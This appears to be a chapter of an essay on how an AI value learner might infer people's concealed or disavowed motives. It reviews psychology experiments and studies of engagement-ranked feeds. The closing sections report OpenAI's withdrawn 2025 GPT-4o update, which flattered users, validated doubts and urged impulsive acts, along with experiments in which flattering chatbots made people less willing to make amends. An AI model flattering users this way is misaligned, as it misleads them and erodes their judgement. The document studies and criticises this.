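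Morris and colleagues showed each chooser's decisions to another person and paid that person for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers had information that their choices didn't reveal. If people explained themselves much as they would explain a stranger, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, the observers should have done as well as the choosers.

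Older studies had found less self-knowledge. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017), an essay on how to detect hidden influences, cites a 1972 study of stockbrokers in which the correlation between stated and actual weights was only 0.34. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants weighed every attribute, and they think such studies underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone did.

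These findings are encouraging for a learner that asks people why they chose a flat. But people have little reason to hide an interest in kitchens, and the researchers had told them at the outset to pay attention to how they were choosing. The studies therefore don't establish how well people would report a liking for status or a reluctance to live near people of another race.

### Priming and its replications

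Some psychologists have made the much stronger claim that a passing cue, or prime, can change what people do without their knowledge. In a famous experiment that John Bargh and colleagues published in 1996, students unscrambled sentences. Those whose sentences contained words associated with old age then walked more slowly down a corridor.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?*, repeated the experiment with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors, and found that the words didn't affect walking speed. In a second experiment, with 50 people, they led some experimenters to expect the primed participants to walk slowly and others to expect the opposite. The primed participants walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. This suggests that experimenters can unintentionally communicate what they expect, although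 it doesn't prove that this happened in 1996.

Other well-known results have failed to replicate. In a 1998 study, people who had imagined a professor did better on a trivia quiz than people who had imagined football hooligans. O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) combined new tests from 23 laboratories, with 4,493 participants, and found a difference of 0.14 percentage points. By contrast, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, averaged several hundred studies and found a moderate effect, which remained after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But such corrections rely on assumptions about what went unpublished, so large replications with a plan fixed in advance are stronger evidence about the effects they test.

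Newell and Shanks also reviewed research on judgement from several cues, on whether people choose better without deliberating, and on decisions under uncertainty. They found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in any of it. In their view, researchers had often measured awareness badly and too readily accepted conclusions that matched their intuitions. A learner therefore shouldn't start by assuming that hidden cues drive most of what people do.

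The failures don't rule out hidden motives, though. Unlike a student primed with words about old age, who has no reason to want to walk slowly, a prejudiced employer has a reason to choose one candidate over another and to give a different explanation.

### Giving people an excuse

If people hold back from acting on a motive because it would look bad, they should act on it more when they can offer an innocent explanation. Psychologists and economists have used this idea to study motives without relying on what people say about them.

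Snyder, Kleck and colleagues (1979), in *Avoidance of the Handicapped*, asked students to choose one of two places to watch a film. Someone was already sitting in each place, and one of these people appeared to have a physical disability. When both places showed the same film, more than half the students sat with the disabled person. When the films were different, fewer than one in five did. The experimenters varied which film was playing beside which person, so a general preference for one film couldn't explain the result. The students seem to have used the choice of film as an excuse to avoid the disabled person.

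The researchers thought people wanted to avoid disabled people and were hiding it. But a student could just as easily have believed she was choosing the film. She might also have been worried about saying the wrong thing, which is different from dislike and which she might freely admit. In the other condition, some students may have sat with the disabled person only because moving away would have looked rude. The experiment involved few students, and its result is better evidence that excuses matter than of how much they matter.

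*In a Very Different Voice* (1997), by Daniel Batson and colleagues, tested whether people wanted to be fair or only to look fair. Each participant assigned one task to themselves and another to a fictitious second participant. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, while the other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers told participants that the other person would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. They also provided a coin and mentioned that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance.

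Of 20 participants, ten tossed the coin in private and ten didn't. Nine people in each group gave themselves the better task. If all ten who tossed a fair coin had followed the result, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%. Tossing the coin evidently let people feel or appear fair without having to accept the result.

These participants almost certainly saw how the coin landed, so in one sense they must have known what they were doing. But those who tossed it and took the better task rated their decision as more moral than did those who took it without tossing. They may have persuaded themselves that the first toss was only practice, or that they hadn't settled what heads meant. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and colleagues labelled the sides of the coin to remove the second excuse, and people still favoured themselves. When participants decided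 in front of a mirror, those who tossed the coin gave themselves the better task about half the time. This fits the idea that people had been avoiding comparing their behaviour with their standards, although the groups were small and a mirror could also make someone feel watched.

People can also give themselves an excuse by not finding something out. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had participants choose between two options. One gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, and the other gave them $5 each. When choosers knew all of these payments, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, choosers knew their own payments, but the $6 option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5. They could click a button to find out which, for free, but about 44% didn't. When the payments were in fact the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split.

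A person who doesn't click can truthfully say he didn't know he was harming anyone, but he may not have clicked because he was incurious or overlooked the button. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), Zachary Grossman found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance than when it was the default. Some of the original participants may therefore have been passive, although passivity can itself be an excuse.

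Later research has found the same general pattern. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined studies with more than 6,000 participants and found that about 40% avoided free information about how their decisions affected others. Generous choices were roughly 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. These results don't show what the participants who avoided it told themselves. One may have avoided it because he knew he would feel obliged to give up a dollar, in which case he concealed his motive. Another may not have realized he was protecting himself, and a third may have had no such motive.

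### How a learner could copy the design

A value learner could look for the same pattern by varying whether an innocent reason is available and checking whether choices shift. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* describes a hypothetical manager who reviews job applications and unconsciously prefers men, but consciously wants to treat the sexes equally. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's sex, he can see this and will be indifferent. If one applicant also has a PhD and the other an MBA, he will feel drawn to the man and won't be able to tell how much of the attraction comes from the man's qualification.

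The learner needs to give the PhD to the man in half the mixed pairs and to the woman in the other half. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a preference for men from a preference for PhDs. The invented percentages below show how often two managers might choose the man.

| Manager | Same degree | Man has the PhD | Woman has the PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers PhDs | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| Slightly prefers PhDs, and favours men when there is an excuse | 50% | 75% | 65% |

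Across both kinds of mixed pair, the first manager picks the man half the time and the second picks him 70% of the time. The second manager might explain one choice by praising research training and the next by praising business experience. Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains why this manager picks the man 70% of the time.

The design only works if the excuse isn't itself a good reason for the shift. Suppose a system told the hospital donor that the appeal had probably reached its target and he then gave less. He might have been glad of the excuse, or he might have decided that another charity needed the money more. In the seating study, swapping the films around could cancel out the appeal of each film, but the learner can't vary whether a hospital needs money. If it relies on excuses that arise naturally, the occasions with an excuse may also differ from the others in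 other ways. Creating excuses with false CVs or false news about an appeal would deceive people, which is also the objection to Biechy and colleagues' forced failures.

Even a well-run experiment of this kind rarely identifies one person's motive. In Batson's study, ten people tossed the coin, and about five of them should have won the better task fairly. Nine took it, so perhaps four of those nine ignored the result. The evidence that some of them cheated is strong, but a system that accused any one of the nine would be wrong more often than right. The problem is worse in the seating and payment experiments, because each person made the choice in only one condition, and nobody observed what the same person would have done without the excuse.

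A learner that follows someone for months has an advantage here, since it can observe the same person many times with and without an excuse. But it would need a lot of choices. If the biased manager saw 20 mixed pairs, he would pick the man 14 times on average. An unbiased manager would do so at least 14 times about 5.8% of the time, so a system that flagged everyone with 14 or more would wrongly flag about 58 of every 1,000 unbiased managers. It would also miss about 39% of managers with the bias in the table. With 100 mixed pairs, an unbiased manager would reach 70 by chance less than once in 20,000 times. By then, however, the real manager might have noticed what the pairs had in common and started to choose differently. (Psychologists have also developed tests that score individuals on implicit attitudes, which raise separate problems.)

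Even if the learner established that one manager favours men whenever he has an excuse, this wouldn't show whether he was unaware of the motive or hiding it. As with the hospital donor, his choices could be the same either way.

A designer can sometimes use a result about a group without deciding which members have the motive. If excuses shift hiring decisions across a company, its software could ask every manager to say how much each qualification matters before showing any applicants. If people tend not to press a button that reveals how their choices affect others, the software could show those effects by default. Both changes make it harder to act on a hidden motive, and they apply equally to everyone, whether or not they have one.

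## Measurements of motives that differ from what people report

Experiments with excuses can reveal a motive in a group, but an assistant usually serves one person. It would help if a psychologist could measure how much the hospital donor cares about his standing, whatever he says about his gifts. Two well-known psychological tests are meant to measure what people leave out of their self-reports. Neuroscientists have also tried to separate the processes that make an animal or a person pursue something.

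### Stories about pictures

In the older test, people make up stories about pictures. *Realization of affiliation goals, interpersonal identity development, and well-being* describes giving this test to German and Zambian adolescents. Participants looked at each of six pictures for 30 seconds and had five minutes to write about it. They had printed questions to remind them to explain who the people were, what had led up to the scene, what the people wanted and how it would end.

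Trained coders then count the signs of each motive. Someone who keeps writing about friendships gets a high score for affiliation, the capacity to enjoy close relationships. The other two standard motives are achievement (the capacity to enjoy mastering difficult tasks) and power (the capacity to enjoy having an impact on others). Psychologists call these motives implicit because they think people are unaware of them operating.

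Researchers decide what to count in people's stories by arousing a motive in some of them and seeing how their stories change. In a version of the test for sexual motivation, people who had just seen arousing pictures or films wrote stories with more sexual allusions, according to *Sex Differences in Sexual Motivation in Humans and Other Mammals* (2024). *Sexual Motivation (Desire)* (2025) presents that version as a way to avoid the serious deficiencies of self-report. One of the test's pictures shows a man leaning over a woman to teach her how to hold a billiard cue.

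David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in 1989 that stories and questionnaires measure two separate systems of motives. In their view, implicit motives, which the stories measure, predict what people keep doing of their own accord over months or years because they enjoy it. The motives people claim on questionnaires predict what they choose when a situation makes clear what others expect. If so, an AI would need both kinds of score to predict one person's behaviour.

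*Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples with 6,151 people, most of them students. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between questionnaire scores and story scores was 0.13. Knowing someone's questionnaire score would reduce the typical error in guessing their story score by less than 1%. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, a reanalysis of three studies with 309 people, found that people's stated goals matched their questionnaire scores but not their story scores. Asking about goals instead of motives therefore doesn't get a learner any closer to the story score.

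The correlation for power was only 0.04. Köllner and Schultheiss had predicted a low figure, partly because people may not want to admit on a questionnaire that they enjoy influencing others. If so, concealment would explain some of the gap. But the margins of error for the three motives overlapped, so power may not differ from the other two.

McClelland and his colleagues predicted a correlation near zero, but one would also appear if the stories measured nothing stable. The evidence on reliability doesn't rule this out. Agreement between coders averaged 0.86 in the studies that reported it as a correlation, but those studies covered only about a third of the 167 results. Agreement also shows only that two coders read a story the same way, and the person who wrote it might write a very different one next month. Psychologists usually check a test by seeing whether its parts agree with each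 other, but specialists in picture stories consider that check unsuitable for these stories.

Cheaper versions of the test, some of which have people look at pictures and tick statements about them, may not measure whatever the stories measure. Schultheiss (2021), in *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, argues that these picture-and-statement tests measure something close to what people say about themselves. Even a perfectly accurate score for the power motive wouldn't show that the donor disavowed it.

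### Sorting words against the clock

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort things into categories. In one round, a person presses the left key for flowers and pleasant words and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In another, insects share a key with pleasant words. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. The usual score is the difference between the two rounds' average response times, divided by the standard deviation of the person's response times. Someone who averages 750 milliseconds in one round and 900 in the other, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.5.

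*Implicit association tests for all* (2026) traces the test to the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who proposed that past experience affects people in ways they may be unable to report. For the manager who favours men when he has an excuse, the test might pair men's and women's names with words about competence. If the test worked well, a learner could detect his bias without watching him make a hundred hiring decisions.

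*Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* (2022), an editorial on two decades of research, concludes that the test predicts behaviour weakly and adds almost nothing to predictions based on what people say about themselves. Part of the trouble is that a score depends not only on an association but also on how well someone can override it and whether they find another way to sort the items. Sherman and Klein (2021), in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, argue that confusing these influences makes differences and changes in scores hard to interpret. If the manager's score fell after a training course, he might have lost the association or become better at suppressing it.

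A 2019 paper by Patrick Forscher and colleagues examined nearly 500 studies of ways to change scores on tests of this kind. Many procedures changed the scores, usually slightly. They hardly changed behaviour, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. Most of the studies used a single short session, so a lasting change in scores might still affect behaviour. But a company that lowered its managers' scores would have little reason to expect fairer hiring.

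In studies, people have predicted their scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) fairly accurately, although many psychologists have assumed that it measures attitudes people don't know they have. Adam Hahn and colleagues found this in 2014 when they asked people to predict their scores for several social groups before taking the tests, and later studies have found the same for other topics. In *Awareness and Calibration* (2024), 104 people predicted how they would score for different baked goods, and the correlation between a person's predictions and scores averaged 0.41, with a median of 0.59. These correlations measure how well each person predicted the pattern of their scores across the foods, so someone could know that he reacts better to croissants than to muffins and still misjudge how strongly he reacts to both.

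People might predict their own test scores accurately by guessing what most people's scores look like. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, checked this with five tests of gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge explained part of the accuracy, but people's own predictions matched their scores better than either the typical pattern or the predictions of randomly chosen others. Making the predictions also led people to acknowledge bias.

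The philosopher Jules Holroyd thinks people infer their implicit attitudes from their own behaviour rather than having direct access to them. *A Patchier Picture Still* replies that nobody can observe what they will do on a test they haven't taken. This isn't decisive, because people can remember their past behaviour. On either view, it is misleading to call the attitudes unconscious. A 2025 study of researchers' careers, *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?*, still describes implicit associations as mostly inaccessible to the people who have them. But *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences* (2025) points out that "implicit" in the test's name originally referred to measuring an attitude indirectly.

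If the manager can predict his score, he may know that he prefers men and be hiding it. He might also fake the result. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* (2023) cites evidence that people can control their responses, and that IAT scores about race may reflect the same underlying attitude as self-reports. It's also possible that he pairs men with competence quickly because of what he has seen in films and offices, without preferring to hire men.

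*A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* (2026) recommends treating the result of a single test session as provisional, and suggests asking whether the test conditions resemble those in which bias occurs. A timed test may be somewhat relevant to a manager who skims 80 CVs in a morning, but less relevant to one who spends an hour with each candidate.

### Wanting something that was always unpleasant

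The woman with the book may feel drawn to short videos and get little pleasure from them. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that the brain handles this attraction and pleasure separately. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reviewed research on dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another, and added a new study of rats that had lost most of their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine produces what they call incentive salience, which makes a reward or a sign of it attractive and hard to ignore, and that it doesn't produce pleasure or the learning of rewards. They also call incentive salience "wanting", with quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered desire, and they call the pleasure "liking".

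In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested where this attraction comes from. They put about a dozen rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. Each time, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

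The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever came out again, this time with no salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, and sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

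Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain why habit can't easily account for the rats' approach to the lever. Every experience of this lever had been bad, so habit would have kept them away. Planning from remembered outcomes doesn't explain it either, because the rats remembered intense salt only as disgusting. They conclude that the brain gave the lever a new value by combining its knowledge of what the lever predicted with the current state of the body.

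Wanting and liking changed together in this experiment, so it doesn't show that animals can want what they don't like, though it is sometimes taken as proof of that. Over 80% of the rats also made the facial and tongue movements of pleasure when the lever appeared, and they seemed to enjoy the salt when they later tasted it. The experiment separates present wanting from past enjoyment. Evidence that wanting can be separated from present enjoyment has to come from other research, such as the work on rats without dopamine. The role of dopamine in salt appetite is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to the theory, left rats' appetite for salt intact.

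Rats don't always adjust so quickly. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes compares the result with an experiment in which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were thirsty instead, they favoured the lever only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that the body's current needs can change an animal's response to something about to happen, but have less effect on actions a few steps away from the reward.

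Balleine had noticed a similar split between two steps in getting food. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever after they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. A learner would infer that these rats wanted food if it counted lever presses, and that they didn't if it counted visits to the flap. The woman may open the app whenever she sees her phone and close it after one video because she is tired. The number of times she opens it and the minutes she watches would then support different conclusions about how much she wants to watch.

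### Habit and planning in a space game

Many people use "habit" for things they do but wish they didn't. A game called the two-step task is supposed to measure how much someone relies on habit. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a version in which players choose one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens, which may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so drifts between 25% and 75% during the game, so players have to keep learning.

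The unusual flights distinguish the two ways of choosing. When one leads to treasure, a player who follows habit chooses the same ship again because it was just rewarded. A player who plans switches to the other ship because it is more likely to reach the planet with the treasure.

| Last flight | Last result | Habit-like choice | Planned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual planet | Treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
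| Usual planet | Nothing | Other ship | Other ship |
| Other planet | Treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
| Other planet | Nothing | Other ship | Same ship |

Real players seem to do some of each. To measure the balance, researchers fit a weight w to a person's choices:

value of a ship = w × planned value + (1 − w) × habit value

For example, suppose the best alien on the red ship's usual planet pays 70% of the time, and the best on the blue ship's usual planet pays 40%. The planned value of the red ship is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, and that of the blue ship is 0.49. But the blue ship has had a lucky run, so the habit values are 0.45 for red and 0.60 for blue. A player with w = 0.7 values red at 0.56 and blue at 0.52, so she takes the red ship. With w = 0.4, the values are 0.51 and 0.56, so she takes the blue ship.

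Some findings suggest that w measures something real. When players had to keep numbers in mind during the game, their choices showed almost no sign of planning. Other researchers have linked a lower w to alcohol dependence. But in simulations of the original game, planners earned no more than players who followed habit, so players with a low w may sensibly be saving effort.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, raised a more basic doubt about the standard analysis. When they gave players more detailed instructions, the players made mostly planned choices and showed little or no sign of simple habit. Their simulations also showed that someone who plans with a wrong idea of the game can appear to mix planning and habit. For example, a player who thinks some ships are lucky will go back to a ship that has just produced a reward,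 wherever it flew. The standard analysis will count this as habit, although she is carrying out a plan.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an account of the research for general readers, reports ample evidence that real players form such wrong ideas. A 2018 poster by the same researchers describes two early versions of the task whose instructions included a story explaining the unusual flights. The version with magic carpets had 21 participants, and the one with spaceships had 24. Both samples are small, although the published paper also reanalysed older data.

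People don't always plan, however. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) had people start a similar task without explaining how it worked. At first the players mostly repeated choices that had been rewarded, and only a minority came to plan from experience alone. Planning became much more common once the researchers explained the structure, so w depends heavily on what a player understands about the game. It also depends on the game itself. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn when to use each strategy, and report that the balance between them depends on the demands of the environment. A weight measured in a space game may therefore be a poor guide to how the same person uses her phone.

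### Looking for real values in one brain system

Muehlhauser had hoped that the planning system might hold a person's real values. The two-step task can't support that hope, because habit and planning both seek the same treasure and differ in how they estimate which ship will get it. A player's w of 0.4 therefore doesn't show whether part of her wants something she would disown.

The two processes, habit and planning, also seem to affect each other. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, asked players to rate a feature of the game that had no bearing on the rewards. Rewards changed these ratings, but the change depended on whether the player should have made the choice that led to the reward. Planning had apparently helped to train the simpler, habitual values. In rats, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven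 Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that after the animals had eaten their fill, signals of food immediately triggered less dopamine release, without any new training. They concluded that both processes govern dopamine release. A designer who wanted to discard the habits and keep the plans would struggle to separate them.

Planning doesn't supply its own values either. As Dayan and Berridge describe it, a planner needs an estimate of how good each result would be, which may come from memories of tasting or feeling something similar. Based on their memories, the rats expected intense salt to be disgusting, which was wrong once their bodies seemed to need it. The process that drew them to the lever made better use of their bodies' signals. The same kind of process can draw an addict back to a drug, so a learner can't always trust it. But whether a learner should respect a pull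 seems to depend more on the pull and the circumstances than on the part of the brain that produces it.

### What a test could tell a learner about one person

| Measure | What it might add to a model of one person | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Picture stories | A general liking for achievement, company or influence | The person might write different stories next month |
| IAT | Which ideas the person pairs quickly | Weak link to behaviour, and people can fake it |
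| Wanting and liking | Whether a cue's pull changes with the state of the body | The clearest evidence comes from the approach and facial movements of rats |
| Two-step task | How much the person plans | Misunderstanding the game looks like habit |

Even a moderately reliable test reveals little about one person. Suppose people's scores at two sittings correlate at 0.5 and the donor scores one standard deviation above the average for power. The best estimate of his true level is half a standard deviation above the average, with a 95% range from about 0.5 below it to 1.5 above. He has roughly a one in six chance of being below average. Averaging four sittings would raise the reliability to 0.8, if he didn't get bored or work out what the test was for. Even with an accurate score, a learner would still have to connect a general liking for influence to the extra £30 he gives when his colleagues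 can see.

Laboratory tasks and self-reports can disagree about cravings too. Köllner and Schultheiss cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which questionnaires about impulsiveness correlated at only about 0.10 with laboratory tasks meant to measure it. If the woman describes herself as impulsive on a questionnaire but doesn't act impulsively in a task, a designer has no good reason to trust the task result over her own account.

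The two-step weight would be the easiest of these measures for a learner to use, because it is already a number in a model of choice. It belongs in the model's planner, not its reward function, and the learner should treat it as very uncertain outside the game. The salt experiment suggests that recording the state someone is in when she chooses would be more practical. If the woman opens the videos mainly when she has slept badly, the learner can use that to predict her evenings better than it could from the count of eight out of ten alone, and can ask her about tiredness rather than willpower.

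An easier alternative to giving the manager the IAT would be to ask him what score he expects. He may lie, but he could also fake the test. Rahmani Azad and colleagues' results suggest that an honest man would predict the pattern of his results fairly well and might admit to some bias in doing so. His answer would still need to be checked against whom he hires, and it wouldn't show whether he objects to the bias. His reaction times and his stories about pictures can't show that either.

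## What deployed recommenders and chatbots have learned

Social networks and chatbot companies record what their users click, answer and rate, and can train systems on those records without asking why users did any of it. Researchers have compared some of these systems with what users say they want. One company released a chatbot update trained partly on its users' approval, then withdrew it within days.

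### Political tweets that readers wanted less

In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with each one, for example by replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In the company's own randomised experiments, people spent longer on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people would also have chosen those tweets deliberately.

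Engagement figures aren't enough to answer that question, because someone whose feed is full of angry tweets may have chosen to follow angry people. Comparing the tweets the algorithm selects with the newest tweets from the accounts she follows rules out that explanation, but she might still prefer those people's angry tweets. The researchers therefore made this comparison and also asked people about each tweet.

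In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. They showed each user both sets in a random order and asked what emotions each tweet's author was expressing, how the tweet made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations (SD). One SD is the typical spread of the answers about the newest tweets.

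| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the newest ones, but they wanted its political tweets less. The algorithm's political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 SD. They left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17 SD) and a little better about their own (by 0.08 SD). Readers of the algorithm's tweets also felt slightly happier.

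A difference of 0.18 SD is small, and many users were probably content with the political tweets they got. The audit also didn't record whether participants engaged with the tweets they said they didn't want. Milli and colleagues infer a conflict between engagement and stated wishes from how the ranking worked and from Twitter's experiments on other users.

Nobody asked the participants why they might react to an angry tweet. Someone who says she doesn't want more tweets like it might enjoy the anger and wish she didn't, or she might reply only to correct a falsehood. In the second case, she would be rejecting the tweet without disowning a motive.

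### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each reader's roughly twenty tweets by whether the reader wanted similar tweets, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

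The researchers contrast this with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, which looked at race and religion instead of politics. There, ranking by engagement showed people more from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. One explanation is that people are happy to favour their own party but don't want to favour their own race. If so, people often endorse their partisanship, and a learner that discounted it as an automatic bias would overrule its users. Another possibility is that people felt freer to admit to partisanship than to racial bias, in which case the Facebook survey missed a motive that people concealed.

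In a variant, Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that a user had rated equally by favoring those that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side, and it left users no worse off by their own ratings. The preference for less hostility came from the researchers, though.

All these lists drew on about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

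### Replies from people who object

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of the gap between engagement and stated wishes comes from misreading what people do. In autumn 2024, the team recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values a language model identified in the posts. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking of values exactly reversed the other.

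The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The researchers also recorded what people did on X over the next 24 hours, and the result depended on the action:

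| Action | Correlation with stated values, Democrats | Correlation with stated values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they reply to those too. They say this explanation still needs a causal test. It also rests on only 961 actions by 149 people. If their overall reply rate of 6.8% applies to those actions, about 65 were replies.

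If the explanation is right, it doesn't require a disavowed motive. A woman who replies to a post that offends her is acting on her values and would say so. The system mistakenly counts her objection as a sign that she wants more posts like it. A designer could correct much of that error by giving replies less weight, without modelling inner conflict. Some people presumably enjoy a fight and regret it afterwards, but the system couldn't distinguish their replies from hers.

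Clicks and downloads also depend on what a system has already shown people. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* describes an experiment called MusicLab, in which people heard unknown artists' songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with a few early downloads drew more attention and so gained more downloads, and a song's quality poorly predicted its eventual popularity. A learner that treated those downloads as preferences would partly learn the effects of the ranking.

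### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

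OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and several other changes, each beneficial when considered separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

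Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment without figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data.

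OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may have had an appetite for praise that they would disown, like the person with an addiction in Dragan's example, who gives higher ratings to answers that feed the habit. Or they may have enjoyed the compliments at first and grown tired of them with repetition, which could also explain why a user would give a thumbs-up on Monday and complain on Friday.

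Users may also disagree with each other. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people posted about ChatGPT's flattery. Some said its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position, and some lost confidence in their own work when they realised the praise had been empty. Others valued the validation and compared it to established methods in psychotherapy. The critical users had disavowed the flattery, at least once they recognised it, while the others had considered it and approved. Averaging the two groups' ratings would hide this disagreement.

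### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering version of GPT-4o. Those given the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

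The researchers instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that takes the other person's, and some of the difference may come from people disliking the critical chatbot. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who thought they were right may have been.

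Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, so as far as they knew, they weren't choosing flattery. If they enjoyed hearing that they were right and mistook that pleasure for a sign of good advice, they didn't recognise their motive, but it would count as disavowed only if they rejected it once they learned of it. Cheng and colleagues think preferences may shift once people can see the flattery, but leave testing this to future research.

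Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a fairer comparison. Their neutral chatbot gave several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, 500 people talked briefly with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, without knowing which was which, and then picked one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with a third under an even split. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

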